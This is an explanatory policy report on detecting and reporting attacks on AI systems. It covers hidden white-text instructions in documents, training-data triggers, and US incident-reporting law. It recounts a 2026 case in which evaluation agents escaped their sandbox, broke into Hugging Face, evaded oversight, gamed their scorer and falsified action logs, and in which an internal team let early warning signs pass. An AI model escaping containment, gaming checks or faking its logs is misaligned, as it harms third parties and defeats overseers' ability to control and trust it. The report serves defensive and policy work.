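Some attacks will get past any test, and the agency will usually first notice them as ordinary wrong answers. Suppose an official spot-checking reports marked routine finds a three-day-old report of a gas leak. The model may have made an ordinary mistake, the error may come from a known weakness, such as trouble reading scanned pages, or someone may have manipulated the model. The agency needs to find out which, because developers correct errors and the system's owner decides whether to accept a known weakness, but the agency should report an attack to the security office and perhaps to other agencies.

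### Error, known weakness or attack

The contractor can start by running the report through the model again several times, because a language model's answers vary and one rerun proves little. If the report contains a sentence in white text saying that engineers have already repaired the leak, the contractor can run it 20 times with that sentence and 20 times without it. If the model marks the report routine 19 times with the sentence and once without it, the sentence almost certainly caused the wrong label. If the text looks clean but last month's model labels the report correctly, the contractor should check the newest training records for a trigger.

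These checks only work if the contractor has kept the right evidence.

| Evidence to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The full text as the model received it, with attachments | Whether it contained a hidden instruction, a trigger or evasive wording |
| The model version, its settings and the agency's instructions | Whether the contractor can reproduce the wrong answer |
| Data lineage: which records trained this version, who sent them and who labelled them | Whether the same code or phrase appears in the training data |
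| Tool calls, such as emails sent or files opened | What the model did besides choosing a label |
| The sender's earlier reports | Whether somebody tried several wordings |

A rerun can show what caused the wrong label, but not whether the sender intended it. The sender may have copied the text from a web page without noticing the invisible sentence. If the agency waited for proof of intent, it would report very few cases, so it should report suspected manipulation and state how sure it is.

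Many organisations count only network break-ins as security incidents. Suppose the agency finds 30 urgent reports wrongly marked routine in one month, and reruns show that six contained hidden sentences. Nobody stole a password or got past a firewall, so the security office records no incidents. Staff close all 30 cases as model errors and never notice that four of the six concern buildings owned by the same landlord. Nobody warns another agency that uses the same base model about the wording of the hidden sentences.

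The federal definition of an incident is wide enough to prevent this. Under FISMA, an incident includes anything that jeopardises the integrity of information or a system without lawful authority, and a hidden sentence that changes a label arguably does that. The reporting forms fit such attacks less well. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a new form, released on 9 November 2026, with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. Hiding white text in a report somewhat resembles social engineering, but the target is a model rather than a person. An official could reasonably choose social engineering, choose hacking or decide that the form doesn't apply.

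### Who has to report today

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, will extend the duty to companies in sectors such as energy and health. They will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But the duty will not take effect until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. In July 2026 it expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Mascellino reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November.

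The safeguarding clause in defence contracts already requires contractors to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours and to preserve images of the affected computers for at least 90 days. The clause covers actions over a computer network that may harm a system or the information on it, so a contractor could argue either way about whether that includes feeding a model a doctored report. The images also don't help much if the contractor never stored the text the model received.

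The other channels are voluntary. In January 2025 CISA's public-private partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, produced an AI playbook. It guides partners on sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities "associated with AI systems" and describes what CISA does with that information (CISA, 2025). Of the existing channels, this one best fits the triage system because it covers weaknesses in AI as well as break-ins.

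| Channel | Status | Stolen weights | Hidden text in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies' reports to CISA | Mandatory | Yes | Arguably, but no obvious place on the form |
| Critical-infrastructure law | Mandatory once the final rule takes effect | If the company is covered and the harm is serious enough | Only if the harm is serious enough |
| Defence contractors' clause | Mandatory | If the weights, or the network holding them, fall under the clause | Open to argument |
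| CISA's AI playbook | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| Planned AI information-sharing centre | No launch date as of February 2026 | Presumably | Presumably |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Voluntary | Only the software flaw the thief used | No |

*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's sharing centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the centres that companies already belong to instead of building the planned one. That would be quicker, and members already trust each other with embarrassing details. A separate centre would make more sense if it included model developers and people who can reproduce an attack on a model, which a bank's security team may not be able to do.

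The White House ordered the creation of a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in June 2026. It is open, but it coordinates patches for ordinary software, so it has nothing to distribute against a sentence that misleads a machine-learning model.

### Legal protection for sharing

Companies also worry that a report could be used against them in court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability when they share threat information under its terms, but it has lapsed twice. It expired on 30 September 2025, was revived on 12 November, and expired again on 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A funding bill enacted on 3 February restored it until the end of September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Another stopgap then extended it to 11 December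 2026.

The law is therefore in force again, but only temporarily. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

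Short renewals hinder sharing even when no lapse follows, because a company's lawyers can't approve a sharing programme that may lose its legal protection in ten weeks. The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council where government and industry discuss threats, but without the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

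### Registers of flaws and attacks

A flaw in ordinary software usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register, which MITRE runs with government funding. An entry identifies a product and the affected versions, so any organisation can check whether it has the flaw. EchoLeak got a number because it was a flaw in a particular Microsoft product, which Microsoft could fix.

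Suppose instead that a researcher finds a sentence that makes the triage system's base model treat almost any report as routine. Choosing which product the entry should name would be hard, because hundreds of companies may have fine-tuned that model and sold the result under their own brands. The sentence might work 60% of the time on one of these models and 5% on another, so the entry couldn't clearly separate affected versions from safe ones. There may also be no update for the entry to recommend. Publishing the exact sentence would help defenders test their systems, but it would help attackers at least as much.

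MITRE's ATLAS catalogue avoids part of this problem by describing attackers' methods instead of individual flaws. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how hackers behave in networks. Two agencies can use ATLAS to report the same method even if their models have nothing else in common. Its case studies include the poisoning of VirusTotal and the evasion of Proofpoint's email filter. But some of the cases are researchers' exercises, and an agency can't use ATLAS to look up whether its own model is vulnerable. CISA's new form uses ATT&CK terms. Adding ATLAS terms would take little work and would give officials somewhere to record the hidden sentence.

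The AI Incident Database, the best known of its kind, relies heavily on news coverage and records all kinds of AI harm, from wrongful arrests to deepfake fraud, with attacks on AI making up only part of it. The landlord's four reports would never appear there because no journalist would hear of them. The number of entries therefore reflects publicity more than how often attacks happen, and is not a reliable measure of the attack rate. Since 2024 MITRE has also run a scheme in which organisations submit AI incidents confidentially and receive anonymised data from others. This suits embarrassing cases better, although it still depends on somebody recognising the attack.

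Senator Mark Warner has tried to get the government to do more of this work. His 2024 bill would have had NIST and CISA adapt existing vulnerability registers to AI. In July 2026 he introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which also aims to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a hard test of these channels, because the intruders were AI agents and their operator did not know what the agents were doing. Hugging Face hosts models that many organisations download, possibly including the triage system's base model. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in a sandbox that was supposed to have no open internet access. They got out through flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog program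 that supplied them with software packages.

OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed account of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network; on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over Artifactory, and reports the flaw | JFrog |
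| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | Neither company sees the connection |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Hugging Face |
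| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' role | The public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or data sets. An intruder who controlled such a platform could replace both a model file and the fingerprint published beside it, so a contractor should keep its own record of the fingerprint from the first download.

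#### How the channels worked

The channel for reporting ordinary software flaws worked well. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw within a day of finding the damage, and a later Artifactory flaw received a CVE number. No register has an equivalent entry for a model's tendency to break out of a sandbox.

Hugging Face's public statement also helped. When OpenAI sent over the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly before OpenAI, the operator, knew about it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI.

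Reporting inside OpenAI failed earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation and let it run. Their mistake was understandable, because agents in a hacking test are expected to hack, but it is the same mistake as closing a doctored report as a model error. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

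OpenAI's legal duty to report the attack was doubtful. California's frontier AI law gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the incident as excluded because it happened during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena doubt this, since OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to provoke an attack on another company. However, they think the requirement about catastrophic risk would be difficult to meet.

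A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI says it did speak to law enforcement and other authorities. The public got a detailed account because the company chose to publish one. In another case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until September.

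#### What METR found

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

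METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test, as early accounts had assumed. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked another company partly to get round this check, which OpenAI had not built. No one could have reported this within 72 hours, which is a good reason to require a short first notice and a fuller account later.

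Most important for evidence, the agents researched ways to fake the log of their actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR found places where an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran. The trials were small, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes. If the agency lets the triage system use tools, it should record the tool calls on a separate machine that the model can't reach.

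METR's account has limits. OpenAI defined the period, agreed the questions with METR and could remove non-public information, although METR says it has noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI tools that often made mistakes. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the only detailed account of who missed which alert comes from OpenAI.

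Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Other victims may have the same problem. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own servers, and did in hours what would usually take days. The Pentagon and its contractors could not simply do the same, because GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. They would need to choose and test a permitted model before an incident.

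### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, would also set deadlines for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report incidents. According to Vincent, companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to report national security incidents, such as theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report serious weaknesses in a model or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is "material". These reports would be in addition to the certification every 90 days. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules.

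Banks argues that the Pentagon needs this information to stop insiders and spies, and Gillibrand argues that the department is deploying very powerful AI without sensible safeguards. The break-in supports both arguments, because a buyer can test a finished model but can't see whether the supplier's agents have taken over an internal server, and the supplier has obvious reasons not to disclose it. The reporting duty would also cover stolen weights whether or not they count as controlled unclassified information, which would remove one doubt about the existing clause.

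The threshold leaves out the triage contractor, and it may also be unclear for large suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies worth "up to" $200 million each, but the amount spent could be less. Suppliers will object to the cost of certifying everything four times a year. They may also fear the consequences of honesty, since the Pentagon has already excluded Anthropic, partly because of Anthropic's control over its model's behaviour. A company will want assurance that it won't be excluded for reporting that its model evaded a safeguard. A central file on who can access each company's weights would also be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

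Arnold and Llerena, writing about reporting laws in general, suggest answers to some of these objections. Officials could accept a simple notice while a company is still dealing with an incident, promise confidentiality, and let companies combine and anonymise less urgent reports. Anonymity could work for reports of weaknesses, but not for the theft of a model that the Pentagon uses.

The bill is one of several. In June Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which also has 72-hour and seven-day deadlines. PolicyRisk notes that reports under it would have to state whether anyone had accessed or altered model weights or data, which is close to the evidence an investigator needs. A House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would instead require AI companies to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS.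 None of the three has become law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027.

The Banks-Gillibrand deadlines would probably not have prevented the July break-in, even if they had applied to OpenAI. On 27 June staff did not consider the scanning serious, so the seven-day deadline would not have started running. If it had started on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A trigger that requires less judgement would work better, such as an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it. A 72-hour deadline starting on 5 July would have required OpenAI to tell the Pentagon by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
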